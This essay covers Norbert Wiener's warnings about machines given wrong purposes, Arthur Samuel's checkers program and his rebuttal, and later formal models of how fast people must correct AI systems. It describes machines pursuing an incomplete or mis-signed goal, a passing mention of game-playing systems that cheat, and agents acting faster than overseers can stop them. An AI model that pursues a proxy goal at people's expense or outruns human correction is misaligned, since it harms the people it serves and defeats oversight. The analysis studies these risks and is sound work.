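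A few pages later, though, he divided machines that make decisions into two kinds. A machine that cannot learn is completely literal-minded, like the monkey's paw, and people should study the laws of its action before they let it decide anything. A machine that can learn is like the genie, and will "in no way be obliged" to decide as people would have decided or would find acceptable. In both cases he held whoever handed over the decision responsible. He said the same of people who leave their decisions to armies, laboratories and corporations, which he regarded as machines made of flesh and blood.

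Wiener thought Americans had plenty of "know-how" but very little "know-what", the ability to decide what their purposes should be. His example was a prominent engineer who bought an expensive player-piano. The man had no particular interest in the music, only in the mechanism.

Wiener's plainest denial that machines are dangerous in themselves comes from "The Future of Automatic Machinery" (1952), which Samuel (1981) quoted in comments sent to the editor of Wiener's collected works. Wiener argued that the computer was far less complex than the human organism and that its dangers came from its being "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings", not from any independent will. He thought the age of the machine could be one of great prosperity and culture if people kept their primacy over their means of production. Even in this calm paper, he complained about short-sighted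 gadgeteers who drew false and dangerous conclusions.

### Learning from the record

In the preface to the 1961 second edition of *Cybernetics*, Wiener wrote that the social dangers he had warned about had "risen well above the horizon". He also wrote a new chapter on machines that learn and machines that reproduce themselves. There he added Napoleon to his example of Nelson, because Napoleon did well against the Austrians in Italy by knowing how traditional their military thinking was.

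When a learning machine reviews its past games, it learns from its opponents' successes as well as its own failures. In time it may absorb some of their policy, so what it ends up doing depends partly on whom it has played. This is a more specific account of how a machine might depart from its designer's wishes than the talk of defiance in 1949. Wiener had already remarked in 1954 that a poor choice of opponents could more or less ruin such a machine, as the wrong riders ruin a horse, so some of the fault would lie with whoever chose them.

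### Gadget worshippers

In *God and Golem, Inc* (1964), Wiener called unemployment from automation a vital difficulty that was "no longer conjectural". He now mostly blamed a type of engineer, or organiser of engineering, whom he named the gadget worshipper. Gadget worshippers admire machines for being free from human limits of speed and accuracy, and are impatient with people for being undependable and unpredictable. Wiener knew the type best from American business but said it also existed under communism.

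Wiener wrote that one can recognise a gadget worshipper by the subordinates he picks, who are meek, industrious and generally ineffective once he stops directing them. The worshipper is delighted to find that a machine can do some of their work, because it is swift and dependable and never talks back. If his plans are close to immoral, it will not reprove him "even to the extent of a questioning glance". Wiener presented this mainly as a moral danger, but the worshipper also loses information when a machine replaces a subordinate whose hesitation could have alerted him to a mistake.

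Wiener suspected a second motive, though he thought it harder to establish in any particular case. People want to avoid personal responsibility for a dangerous decision, so they place it on chance, on superiors whose policies they cannot question, or on a device they do not fully understand and presume to be objective. Shipwrecked sailors draw lots to decide whom to eat first. Some rifles in a firing squad hold blanks, so nobody has to know that he fired a fatal shot. The Nazi official Adolf Eichmann relied on the same kind of excuse at his trial. Wiener expected the official who pushes the button in the last atomic war to ease his conscience this way.

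If he was right about this motive, people may fail to understand their machines because it is convenient not to. More time and better explanations would then be only a partial remedy, since some of the people in charge would prefer not to use either.

Gadget worshippers also expect an automatic world to need less human thought. Wiener called this "palpably false" because a goal-seeking mechanism "will not necessarily seek our goals" unless people design it to. People who carry out a plan themselves can plan part of the way and think again as difficulties arise, but the designer of an automatic machine has to foresee every step. For example, a driver who finds a bridge closed can choose another road, while someone who programs a driverless car must have thought about closed bridges before it leaves. Wiener expected the penalties for errors of foresight to increase enormously as automation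 came into full use.

The demand to foresee every step seems too strong for machines that learn, since engineers build them partly because they cannot do so. A learning car might find its own way around the closed bridge. But its designer would still have to foresee what behavior its measure of success would reward, including behavior nobody would want.

### How weakness used to protect people

Wiener then explained why badly chosen purposes had done relatively little harm in the past. People could get by with a partial and inadequate view of what they wanted because they lacked the technical means to carry it very far. "Human impotence has hitherto shielded us from the full destructive impact of human folly", he wrote. He argued that as engineers become better able to achieve human purposes, they must also become more used to formulating them.

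Wiener's examples come from ordinary life, not computing. Where hunger is the great threat, people can safely aim to produce more food, and where many infants die, it makes sense to tell people to have many children. He compared such dangers to gravity, which pulls in only one direction, so our muscles are always ready for it. Without that pull, an astronaut needs handles to hold on to. Similarly, once people have enough food and good medicine, the old aims can lead to waste or overpopulation, and people have to work out how much of each thing they want.

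Wiener had heard a group of doctors at dinner, one of them a Nobel laureate, discuss a radical attack on old age, and the prospect terrified him. Doctors have always fought death, which could seem a simple purpose while they usually lost. If they could prolong every life indefinitely, humanity could not survive their doing so, and every death would require someone to decide not to prolong a life. The purpose stays the same and becomes dangerous only when doctors can achieve it. A wrong goal in a weak machine might likewise go unnoticed until engineers built a stronger machine.

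Wiener also thought some planners would have reasons to choose the wrong goal for a war game. Nobody had experienced a war in which both sides used atomic weapons, so all estimates of the damage were conjecture. Those who guessed that the country would survive could present themselves as patriots. If such a war was simply self-destruction, generals and admirals would lose much of their purpose, and missile companies would lose a market that was ideal because each missile can be used only once. He expected many of these people to ask for the £200 and "forget to mention that the son should survive".

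Wiener wanted to keep a person in the process where possible. For instance, a translation machine could offer several versions of each sentence and learn from an expert's choices. If it translated English into Danish, a second machine could translate the Danish back into English so that a competent reader could check whether the meaning had survived. He thought that machines which completed medical diagnoses without a doctor would sooner or later produce "much ill health and many deaths". Keeping a person in the process requires an expert with enough time to look at the results, but Wiener pointed out that there are no experts in atomic warfare.

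### The interview of February 1964

Wiener gave a wide audience a shorter version of this diagnosis in *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, an interview published in U.S. News & World Report on 24 February 1964. Asked whether computers might get the upper hand over people, he said there was a definite danger if people were not realistic, and that it was "essentially intellectual laziness". He said people worshipped gadgets, or left decisions to machines because they were unwilling to decide for themselves, which he was willing to call cowardice. If people turned out to be less smart than their machines, he said, that would be suicide, not assassination by the machine. He did not expect machines to learn more than people for a long time, if ever, and thought it would happen only if people stopped learning.

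Wiener told the interviewer that people were using computers intelligently in about 10 per cent of cases. He offered no evidence for the figure, but he explained the other 90 per cent by saying that people often bought a machine to supply intelligence they lacked. He also expected computers to take many more jobs, and said that society would have to stop valuing a man by the job he does. Nobody could undo the knowledge of how to build such machines, but he noted that people who make a new weapon do not have to use it immediately.

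On war, Wiener told U.S. News & World Report that he had no doubt people were considering using learning machines to decide when to push the "big button". Such a machine would need a formal criterion for winning, and he warned, "you'd better be sure that your criterion is what you really want". The 1960 article gave similar advice about fast machines that nobody can interfere with, but here he did not limit it to them. He was also more exact about how machines end up with the wrong purpose, saying that people mistake a formalization of what they want for what they actually want.

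Wiener preferred systems that would tell people what would happen if they pushed the button under many different circumstances, and when not to push it. A fast machine would then inform people before they acted, and they would still make the decision. He replied "If we let them" when the interviewer asked whether machines could declare war and doom mankind.

### Whether he changed his mind

Samuel contrasted the level-headed 1952 paper with what he saw as Wiener's later obsession with the dangers of automation. Some of the evidence supports the shift this suggests, from seeing machines as embodiments of human stupidity to seeing learning machines as a danger in themselves. In the early 1950s Wiener denied that machines had a will of their own or could take control of humanity, but by 1960 he was writing that learning machines escape the complete control of their makers.

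The dates fit less well with the story that Wiener grew more afraid of machines over time. He used his strongest language about machines that might defy us in 1949, three years before the paper in which he blamed our own stupidities. In the 1954 book, he put the genie in the same chapter as his dismissal of the machine for governing. In the 1964 interview, when the story would have him most afraid, he blamed laziness. The interview is weaker evidence than the books because he gave brief answers to someone who kept asking about machines taking over, and he may have wanted to bring the subject back to people. But he blamed gadget worshippers at much greater length in *God and Golem*.

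The two views are also compatible, because Wiener could blame people for giving a machine a bad purpose and still fear the machine that carries it out. A bad choice of purpose is one of the stupidities a machine can embody. A war program that gives up cities for points has no will of its own, but it may keep collecting points after its makers have seen their mistake.

Wiener did change how he described machines that learn. In 1954 he described only the machine that could not learn as literal-minded, and the learning machine as a genie that made its own decisions. By 1964 he expected learning machines to be literal-minded too. If people set one to play for victory, he wrote, it will disregard everything except victory according to the rules. Such a machine finds its own methods but sticks to the goal people gave it, which combines the two complaints of 1949. It is also less rebellious than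 the learning machine of 1954, so on this point his view moved in the opposite direction from the simple story.

Wiener also came to rely less on the crudeness of machines to reassure readers, as he had in 1952 and 1954. Crudeness is reassuring only if the worry is that machines will develop aims of their own. A crude machine can still do enormous harm if people give it a wrong aim and connect it to weapons. By 1964 he thought engineers were removing the limits that had kept bad purposes fairly harmless.

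Wiener's emphasis on speed varied. He counted speed as an advantage of automation in 1940 and again in 1954, then made it central to his warning in 1960. In the 1964 interview, he mentioned rapid work only as something computers do extremely well. In *God and Golem*, he kept the broader point that people cannot turn back soon enough if they cannot inspect what a machine is doing until it has finished.

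## The checkers program and Arthur Samuel's reply

Arthur Samuel thought Wiener had drawn the wrong lesson from Samuel's checkers program. Samuel knew the program far better than Wiener did, so his reply carries some weight. But his technical papers support Wiener on several points that he disputes in the reply.

### How the program chose a move

In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, Samuel (1959) described work he had begun in his spare time. He chose checkers because its rules are simple, although no machine could play it by working out every possibility. A complete search would involve about 10⁴⁰ choices of moves, which he calculated would take 10²¹ centuries at three choices every billionth of a second.

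The program therefore looked a few moves ahead and estimated which side was doing better in each position it reached. It usually looked at least three moves ahead, counting each side's moves separately. If a capture was coming, it looked further, because counting the pieces in the middle of an exchange is misleading. It stopped at twenty moves, when it ran out of memory.

The program couldn't just head for the position with the highest score, since reaching it would require the opponent's cooperation. Samuel had it assume that the opponent would always choose the reply that was worst for the machine. Suppose one move leads to a position worth 9 or 1, depending on the reply, and another leads to a position worth 5 or 4. The program chooses the second move because, under that assumption, the first would lead to the position worth 1.

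The program scored positions with the kind of weighted sum that Wiener described. Samuel himself fixed the most important term, the advantage in pieces. The program used 16 other terms at a time from a list of 38 that he supplied, and worked out how much each should count and whether for or against. Some of these terms had little to do with ordinary checkers lore, and Samuel wrote that he had found them more or less by accident.

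### How a weight changed

Samuel's checkers program could adjust its weights after every move, so it changed them faster than the learning machine in Wiener's account, which stopped to review finished games.

The method relies on the idea that a score obtained by looking ahead is more trustworthy than one calculated from the current position alone. The program saved its score for a position, made its move, waited for the reply and then looked ahead from the new position to get a second score. Samuel called the difference delta. If delta was positive, the first score was probably too low, so the terms that had counted in the machine's favor needed more weight.

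Suppose the program uses only two terms besides the pieces, with a weight of 4 for control of the center and 16 for mobility. It is 7 points ahead in the center and 1 point behind in mobility, so it scores the position at 7 × 4 − 1 × 16 = 12. After the next pair of moves, neither side has lost a piece and looking ahead gives a score of 32, so delta is 32 − 12 = +20. The center term has the same sign as delta, and the mobility term has the opposite sign.

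For each term, the program kept a number between −1 and 1 that recorded how well the term had agreed with delta so far. Say this number is 0.20 for the center and 0.40 for mobility. In the early stages, the program moved the number one-sixteenth of the way towards 1 if the term agreed with delta, and one-sixteenth of the way towards −1 if it disagreed:

center: 0.20 + (1 − 0.20)/16 = 0.25

mobility: 0.40 + (−1 − 0.40)/16 = 0.3125

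The program then reset the weights by dividing the larger number by the smaller, rounding the result down to a whole number n, and making the larger weight 2ⁿ times the smaller one. Before the move, 0.40/0.20 was 2, so mobility counted four times as much as the center. After it, 0.3125/0.25 was 1.25, which rounded down to 1, so mobility counted only twice as much. Mobility, as the leading term, kept the maximum weight of 16, and the center's weight rose from 4 to 8.

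Earlier, the program would have chosen one point of mobility, worth 16, over three points in the center, worth 12. After one pair of moves, the three points in the center are worth 24, and the program chooses them instead. Samuel would have to go back through the arithmetic to find out why.

The program also played against itself. One version, Alpha, changed its weights during each game, while the other, Beta, kept its weights fixed. When Alpha won, Beta adopted Alpha's weights. When Alpha had lost about three times, the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero, on the assumption that Alpha was stuck with a poor policy and needed a large change.

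The weights changed a great deal. In a series of 28 games, Samuel saw at least twenty different terms hold the largest weight at some point. Two of them returned to the top with their signs reversed, so the program was now counting against itself something it had previously counted in its favor.

In an early version, the weights swung back and forth because the program compared a new score with an old one calculated with different weights. Samuel likened this to the instability that long delays cause in an electrical feedback loop. Wiener had described the same instability in a ship's steering engine. Samuel fixed the problem by having the program recalculate the old score after each change to the weights.

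### How well it played

Samuel claimed that after 8 or 10 hours of play, a computer could learn to play better checkers than the person who wrote its program. Wiener gave the figure as 10 to 20 hours, but both men agreed that the machine overtook its programmer.

The program did not have to be very good to beat Samuel. His second report on it, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, describes the programmer as "not a very good checker player". In 1959 he rated a version that learned only by memorising positions as a better-than-average novice. Good amateurs found the version that adjusted its weights "tricky but beatable". That version played the middle of the game well but the opening and ending badly, which fits Wiener's remark that checkers machines were clumsy in the end game.

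The program later gained a much greater reputation. In 1962 it won a game against Robert Nealey, whom IBM presented as a former Connecticut champion and one of the country's best players. The University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, which reprints an account by the checkers programmer Jonathan Schaeffer, corrects this story. Nealey did not win the state title until 1966, and he lost the game through an elementary blunder. In a rematch by post, Nealey won one game and drew five. The program lost all eight of its games against the two players in the 1966 world championship match.

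Samuel acknowledged in 1967 that the program still could not outplay checkers masters. He reported that the world champion, Walter Hellman, had beaten it in all four games of a 1965 match by mail, although it had drawn one hurried game against him in person.

In *Science*, Wiener claimed only that the machine could beat its programmer after some training, which is accurate. But the program could not test his warning about machines that act too fast to correct. It usually took about thirty seconds to move, a bad move could at worst lose a game, and Samuel could restore an earlier set of weights by hand if the learning went wrong.

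### Learning to lose

The 1959 paper contains a small example of a wrong purpose. Samuel had to tell the program that having more pieces than the opponent is good. If he reversed the sign of the term for piece advantage, he wrote, the program would play "give-away" checkers, in which a player tries to lose pieces. Learning would not correct the mistake. The program would only learn to play "a better and better give-away game", because it would judge every change to its weights by how well it was losing.

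Samuel would have noticed a reversed sign as soon as he watched a game, so the mistake was easy to correct. Later experiments with game-playing systems that cheat involve subtler errors. Still, Samuel recognized that his machine could improve its methods but not its goal. He called the sign of the piece term one of the instructions that define the machine's task, and said that the experimenter must set it.

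### Samuel's refutation

Samuel published what he called a refutation of Wiener in *Science* on 16 September 1960. In the passage that Today in Science History reproduces, he wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will. Apart from the occasional malfunction, he said, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He argued that any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's own, or subsidiary ones derived from those by the programmer's rules. He thought anyone who disagreed must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion.

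Wiener could accept that machines have no will. He had said much the same in 1952, and his example of a car hitting a wall does not depend on the car having one. But Samuel's objection was understandable, because Wiener's article includes a genie, a slave who dominates his master, and Butler's prophecy that machines will take control of mankind. A reader could easily think that Wiener was predicting a revolt, and Samuel's objection answers that prediction well.

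The claim that nothing comes out of a machine that was not put in is harder to assess, because it can mean two things. It may mean that everything a machine does follows from its program and the information it receives, which is true of the checkers program if the opponents' moves count as input. Or it may mean that a machine does nothing its programmer did not foresee, which Samuel's own results show is false. He began the 28 games with equal weights because he didn't know the right ones, and he could not have said which terms would end up with the largest weights.

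Arithmetic has the same property. Someone who writes down the rules for multiplication has, in a sense, already specified the product of any two twenty-digit numbers, but he doesn't know what it is until he works it out. Wiener's argument depends only on this kind of ignorance. If the person in charge learns the result after the machine has acted on it, it doesn't help him that the result was implicit in the program.

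The claim even supports Wiener's conclusion. If nothing comes out of a machine except what people put in, it will not supply the good sense that its programmer left out, so people have all the more reason to be sure of the purpose they give it.

Samuel's account of intentions does not distinguish what a programmer wants from what he specifies. The two usually agree, but a programmer who wants to win at checkers might type a minus sign by mistake and so specify a machine that tries to lose. Samuel would presumably say that losing is still "the intention of the programmer" as specified, but this does not answer Wiener, who was warning about cases where the specification differs from what the programmer wants.

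The subsidiary intentions raise a further problem, because the programmer may object to them even though they follow from his own goal. Samuel's program pursued mobility because mobility tends to help a player win pieces, and winning pieces tends to win games. In Wiener's war game, giving up cities follows from the goal of scoring points under rules that somebody wrote, but nobody would have chosen to give them up.

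Four years later, Samuel gave *Fortune* magazine a better argument about understanding. According to Burck (1964), in *Will the computer outwit man?*, Samuel expected programs that would modify their own rules, modify the way they modified them, and even design more powerful machines. But he insisted that man would stay on top, because no machine could do this until people had shown it how, and they would have to understand more than they already did to show it.

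If Samuel was right, people could hardly fall behind in the way Wiener feared, because they would need the understanding to build the machine. However, his own program is evidence against this. He understood how it learned, but it came to play checkers much better than he understood the game, and he had built it without the knowledge he needed to judge its moves. In 1967 he complained that the expert players he consulted could not put their knowledge into words, or at least not into words he could follow.

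The win over Nealey in 1962 shows how long that judgement can take. Samuel annotated the game for publication and praised one of the program's late moves as a masterstroke that made victory certain. Some thirty years later, Schaeffer analyzed the game with the help of a much stronger program and found that the move was a blunder that would have let Nealey draw. Samuel had misjudged the move even though he had the program, the complete record of the game and plenty of time. A checkers master might have caught the error sooner, and the error did no harm, but the case fits Wiener's claim that people may need years to understand a machine's work.

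None of Samuel's objections concerns time, and when he did talk about speed he came close to agreeing with Wiener. He told *Fortune* that his program beat him without using any technique unknown to man. It won through memory, accuracy and speed, which let it do in seconds an analysis that would take a person years. Wiener had made the same observation in 1960 and found it alarming, but Samuel meant it to be reassuring, since it showed that the machine was not superior to people in general.

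### Other reactions in the 1960s

Samuel continued the argument in *Artificial Intelligence* (1962), where he called the new field "neither a myth nor a threat to man." He expected it to reduce unemployment caused by technology, whereas Wiener expected computers to take many more jobs.

*Fortune* made the case for concern mostly by quoting other people. The psychologist Ulric Neisser told the magazine that computers would be no more frightening than people if they really thought as people do. He worried that a computer works single-mindedly on its problem, while a person serves many motives at once and is supposed to do the right thing even in unexpected circumstances. He thought this single-mindedness was harmless in technical work with simple measures of success, but dangerous in military, economic and moral decisions. Wiener had relied on much the same contrast in his war game.

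*Fortune* also summarised an article from *Science* by David Johnson of the University of Washington and Arthur Kobler, a Seattle psychologist. They feared that military computers would react so fast that the people nominally making the decisions would not have time to make them. They argued that until people knew more exactly what they wanted from machines, they should not let automatic systems act on human affairs without realistic human involvement. Their warning is very close to Wiener's, but they put more weight on keeping people in the process.

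Burck called their case one-sided because it rested on supposition rather than experience, although he added that only fools would ignore it. He was right about the evidence, and most of Wiener's examples were also suppositions. His reasons for confidence were weaker. He took the existence of such warnings as a sign that people would heed them, but Wiener had been issuing his own since 1947 and had found even sympathetic union leaders unable to act on them. Burck also argued that a company which left its judgement to machines would lose out to smarter competitors. Competition may discipline a business that can see its mistakes in its accounts in time to change course, but it gives little protection if the first serious mistake is a nuclear war.

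Others objected that Wiener believed too much of what people said about computers. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the whole field for turning modest results into myths. He cited a 1959 talk in which Wiener said that chess machines would answer a master's moves correctly up to some point in the middle game. Dreyfus pointed out that in October 1960 one of the best-known chess programs lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves.

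Seymour Papert, a mathematician at MIT, replied to Dreyfus in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), under the ironic heading "Norbert Wiener Exaggerates". He noted that Dreyfus had left out the next sentence, where Wiener wrote that when chess machines go wrong they "go very wrong and commit absurdities". Wiener had been contrasting weak chess programs with strong checkers programs, and Papert thought the omission unfair. He also thought the episode unimportant, since Wiener was not a leader in the field.

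Papert's defense works for chess, but the passage he restored shows that Wiener did sometimes overrate the machines of his day. In it, Wiener said that experts already recognized checkers programs as better than a master up to the end game. Samuel's reports contradict this, since his program had not reached that level even eight years later. Wiener was more careful in the *Science* article, where his argument does not depend on a machine that can beat a master.

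### Samuel's comments of 1981

Samuel returned to the dispute in March 1981, seventeen years after Wiener's death, when the editor of Wiener's collected works asked him to comment on the 1952 paper about automatic machinery. Samuel told the editor that it was very hard to disagree with Wiener so much and still write a satisfactory review.

In *The Future of Automatic Machinery* (1981), Samuel wrote that Wiener had developed "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation". He thought it ironic that Wiener had not lived to see that these fears were "largely unjustified" and that computers had done a great deal of good. In another version, Samuel complained that Wiener's followers were blaming the computer for man's failings. He also wrote that recent progress in computers would have made Wiener's obsession much worse, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that events had proved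 Wiener wrong.

Samuel had good grounds for saying that computers had been useful and that no disaster of the kind Wiener described had occurred. But Wiener's warning was conditional, so twenty years without a disaster may mean either that the danger was small or that people had mostly not let fast machines make irrevocable decisions. Samuel did not distinguish between these explanations in his comments.

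Samuel and Wiener also agreed more than the word "paranoid" suggests. Samuel wrote that Wiener's 1952 conclusion, which traced the dangers of machines to human stupidity, was still valid. By 1981, Samuel disagreed with him mainly about how serious the danger was.

### How the forecasts turned out

Wiener's friends expected a program to play master-level chess within 10 to 25 years, which meant between 1970 and 1985. According to notes in an online edition of Wiener's article, it took roughly 23 years, near the end of that range. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and he still stood by the prediction in 1964. No computer beat a reigning world champion in a match until 1997.

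Checkers took longer to solve than most people realized. In 1965 the mathematician Richard Bellman thought it safe to predict that the game would be completely decidable within ten years, and magazines in the 1970s reported that computers were already unbeatable at it. According to the University of Alberta page, Schaeffer asked a Canadian funding official in 1992 why his checkers project had been refused a grant, and the official asked whether Samuel hadn't solved the game thirty years earlier. Schaeffer's program Chinook took the world title in 1994, when the champion withdrew because of ill health. His team solved the game in 2007 by proving that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw.

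Samuel's forecasts were mixed. He was right that machines that learn from experience would become common. He told *Fortune* that in twenty years or so businessmen might discuss problems with computers almost as they did with other employees, but that took closer to sixty. He saw one possible exception to human control, a machine as complex as the brain that acted independently of people. He thought building one was about as likely as every American having a coronary on the same night. Nobody has copied a brain, but most of today's AI systems use large artificial neural networks, an approach Samuel set aside in 1959 as much less efficient than his own.

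## What control theory and formal models say about late correction

Mathematics can partly answer whether late correction fails, a question the dispute over Samuel's checkers program could not settle. Wiener had worked on this question in the "Feedback and Oscillation" chapter of *Cybernetics*, but he did not use the results in the *Science* article.

### Correction based on old information

In that chapter Wiener analysed a machine that receives its input minus some multiple of its own output. If the machine only delays what it receives by a fixed time, the multiple must stay below 1 for disturbances to die away. With a multiple of 0.9, a disturbance of 10 units returns as −9, then 8.1, then −7.3, and keeps shrinking. With a multiple of 1.1, it returns as −11, then 12.1, and reaches 26 after ten trips around the loop. Wiener called this "unrestrained and increasing oscillation".

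The length of the delay makes no difference to that limit, because the machine applies each correction only once. But many corrections build up for as long as someone keeps making them, as when a driver holds the steering wheel over. The simplest equation for this kind of correction is

dx/dt = −k·x(t − τ)

Here x is the error, or distance from the target, and dx/dt is how fast the error changes. k is the strength of the correction, and τ is the age of the information the correction is based on.

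The error shrinks smoothly for any k when the information is fresh, but when the information is old, the error dies away only if kτ is less than π/2, or about 1.57. This limit follows from a more general equation in the course notes *Delay Differential Equations*. At the limit, the error swings back and forth forever at the same size. If we write that swing as x = cos(ωt), the two sides of the equation match only when ωτ = π/2 and k = ω, so kτ = π/2.

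One full swing then takes four times as long as the delay, so the information is always a quarter of a swing out of date. When the error passes through zero, the latest report still shows it at its largest. The correction is therefore strongest when nothing needs correcting, and it pushes the system past the target. Each overshoot is smaller than the last if the correction is weak, and larger if it is too strong.

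For example, a trading program might hold 100 more shares than its fixed target. It sells a tenth of the reported excess every second, so k is 0.1 per second. If the reports are ten seconds old, kτ is 1. The program reaches its target after ten seconds, but it keeps selling because the reports still show an excess, and after twenty seconds it is 50 shares short. It then buys some back, and the swings get smaller until it settles at the target.

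If the reports are an hour old, the same rule is ruinous. The program sells 10 shares a second for a whole hour before any report shows a change, which leaves it 35,900 shares short. An hour later it has bought so many that it holds 6.4 million too many. To settle, it would have to trade far more gently:

| Age of reports | Settles without overshooting | Overshoots, then settles | Never settles |
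|---|---|---|---|
| Ten seconds | Up to 3.7 shares a second | 3.7 to 15.7 a second | 15.7 a second or more |
| One hour | Up to 37 shares an hour | 37 to 157 an hour | 157 an hour or more |

These are the sales for each 100 shares of reported excess. The first limit comes from a theorem that Cook uses in *Differential equation with a small delay* to show when a delay is too short to change how an equation behaves. For this equation, kτ must be below 1/e, or about 0.37.

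A program with hour-old reports can still reach its target if it sells 360 times more slowly. But the excess then lasts for hours, which is too long if the excess does its damage in the first few minutes. People can also make things worse by correcting in a hurry. When faulty software at the American trading firm Knight Capital flooded the market with orders in 2012, one attempted repair caused it to send even more.

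Wiener described ways to cope with a delay other than correcting more gently. One is to predict, as a duck hunter does when he aims where the bird will be. Another is to probe with small actions and observe the response. A driver on an icy road who relies on ordinary driving won't learn how slippery it is until he skids. So he gives the wheel a series of small, quick turns, too slight to cause a serious skid but large enough for him to feel how the car responds.

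Probing is the closest thing in *Cybernetics* to a method for learning about a machine before it does irreversible harm. Wiener added that probing works only if the response to small, quick movements is a good guide to the response to slow ones. The same caution applies to testing an automatic system, such as running his bottle factory for a trial week.

Wiener also noticed that slow correction is often good enough. The body controls its temperature and blood chemistry through slower nerves than the ones it uses for walking, and he explained that very few changes in either do serious damage in a fraction of a second. Whether a delay is harmful depends on how the correction time compares with the correction window, so an hour's delay that would ruin the trading program might be harmless in heating a cathedral.

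The delay equation supports Wiener's claim about time but not his remedy, because the trading program has exactly the right target and still fails. The equation also has a fixed k, whereas a learning machine may change how strongly it reacts, or even its target. *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (2026) uses control theory to describe AI agents, which are programs that choose and carry out actions by themselves. The paper does not establish when a system stays stable while its objective or method of control changes, and leaves that question for future work.

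### How many mistakes happen before anyone can stop them

In the delay equation, an error can always shrink back to zero. Wiener worried about harm that nobody can undo, so counting harmful actions is more useful here. The following bound is an original illustration, not a published result.

Suppose a machine takes v actions an hour and a share e of them do permanent harm. People need τ hours to notice the problem, understand it and stop the machine, which by then has taken about e × v × τ harmful actions. If people can bear at most D of these, then

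e ≤ D/(vτ)

Suppose people can tolerate 5 harmful actions and need two hours to stop the machine. At 1,000 actions an hour, it takes 2,000 actions before they stop it, so at most 0.25 per cent of them may be harmful. At 100,000 actions an hour, the limit falls to 0.0025 per cent. If people cut the correction time to 0.02 hours, or 72 seconds, the limit returns to 0.25 per cent. So when a machine becomes a hundred times faster, people have to make its share of harmful actions a hundred times smaller or stop it in a hundredth of the time.

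The calculation assumes that the machine works at a steady speed, that every harmful action does the same damage, and that the machine stops completely once people step in. The figure of 5 harmful actions is also an average. If harmful actions occur independently, there is a 38 per cent chance of more than 5. To bring that chance down to 5 per cent, people would have to lower the limit from 0.25 to about 0.13 per cent.

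If a machine has the wrong purpose, its harmful actions are unlikely to be independent, because one mistake can produce a whole run of them. If every action is harmful, people have 18 seconds to stop the slower machine and 0.18 seconds to stop the faster one, less than most people need to react to a light. People cannot bear even one harmful nuclear launch, so the bound requires e to be zero unless they can stop the launch before it happens. This is close to Wiener's demand that people be "quite sure".

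Being that sure takes a lot of testing. To be 95 per cent confident that a machine does harm less than 0.25 per cent of the time, someone would have to watch about 1,200 trials and see no harm in any of them. For 0.0025 per cent, the number is about 120,000. The trials would also have to resemble real use.

The bound doesn't show how to find e or whether the correction will work. It also treats speed and correction time as independent, although they affect each other. A fast machine produces evidence of a problem sooner, but it may also overwhelm the people watching it. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends measuring how well people detect problems, how long they take, how much attention the work demands and how well they recover. It also points out that an agent that asks for approval after an irreversible action is only notifying the person, who can no longer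 control the outcome.

*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency switches and rollbacks may fail to limit the damage from agents that act at superhuman speed or take irreversible actions. Even when oversight works, it costs money and reduces the independence that makes an agent useful.

Delay matters much less when people care only about average losses. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) analyses a controller that adjusts itself after learning each round's loss, to bring the average loss down to a chosen target. If the controller always learns of a loss within a fixed number of rounds, the delay adds only a term that shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of rounds. This result is useful for a spam filter, which can make up for an early mistake with thousands of good decisions, but not for a system in which one early loss prevents any further rounds.

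### A purpose that leaves something out

Wiener didn't explain why a slightly wrong purpose should lead to disaster. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) offers a possible reason. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so a machine cannot keep increasing all of them. The machine's goal includes only some of the attributes, and it keeps changing the world in small steps to score better on that goal.

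Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designer wants the largest possible sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but puts only revenue and engagement quality into the machine's goal. The squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100, a limit that represents limited user attention and screen space.

Suppose revenue and quality start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total of 16. As the machine shifts resources, the total rises to 20, with all four at 5. The machine then continues until revenue and quality reach about 7.1 and the other two fall to zero, which lowers the total to 14.1. The machine's own score, which counts only revenue and quality, rises from 2 to 10 to 14.1, so anyone who watches only that score will see steady progress and have no reason to stop at the best point.

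The final loss is small here because diversity and well-being can't fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that pursuing an incomplete goal can lower the person's utility (how good the outcome is for her) without limit. The proof assumes that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, as can happen when each further increase in an attribute adds less value. It also assumes that at least one neglected attribute can fall far enough to do serious damage. Under these conditions, every goal that leaves something out eventually does harm, whichever method the machine uses to pursue it.

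The theorem fits Wiener's war game, in which the machine can give up cities for points, and it shows that the danger doesn't depend on an especially foolish goal. But it describes what happens if nobody ever stops the machine. A person who stops it early may be better off than before, as the designer would be at 20.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell let the person check the machine at regular intervals and either switch it off or give it a new goal. Checks alone are not enough. In the worst case, the machine ruins a neglected attribute for a negligible gain before the first check, so the person's safest policy is to switch it off at once. To get a better result, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume the machine is efficient, meaning that it gives up neglected attributes only in exchange for progress on its goal.

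In this model, the person also puts into each new goal the attributes that matter most to her at that moment, taking into account how much of the limited resources each one uses. This creates a region around the present state of the world where any change that better meets the machine's goal also benefits her. She is safe if she can always change the goal before the machine moves the world out of that region. If the region extends 10 units in every direction and the machine moves the world 2 units a day, she has to check the machine every five days. At 20 units a day, she has to check it twice a day.

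This is very close to Wiener's argument about time, because speed is again multiplied by delay. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe the condition as a limit on how fast the robot may change things, given how long people need to respond. Their solution differs usefully from his in that the person never has to find the complete purpose, only one that is good enough until the next check.

Another remedy is to make the machine hold every neglected attribute constant, so that any progress on its goal is real progress. Combined with regular updates, this leads in theory to the best possible outcome, but it is hard to tell a machine to hold constant a long list of things nobody has written down. Wiener had made a similar point about failsafe devices.

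### How close the purpose has to be

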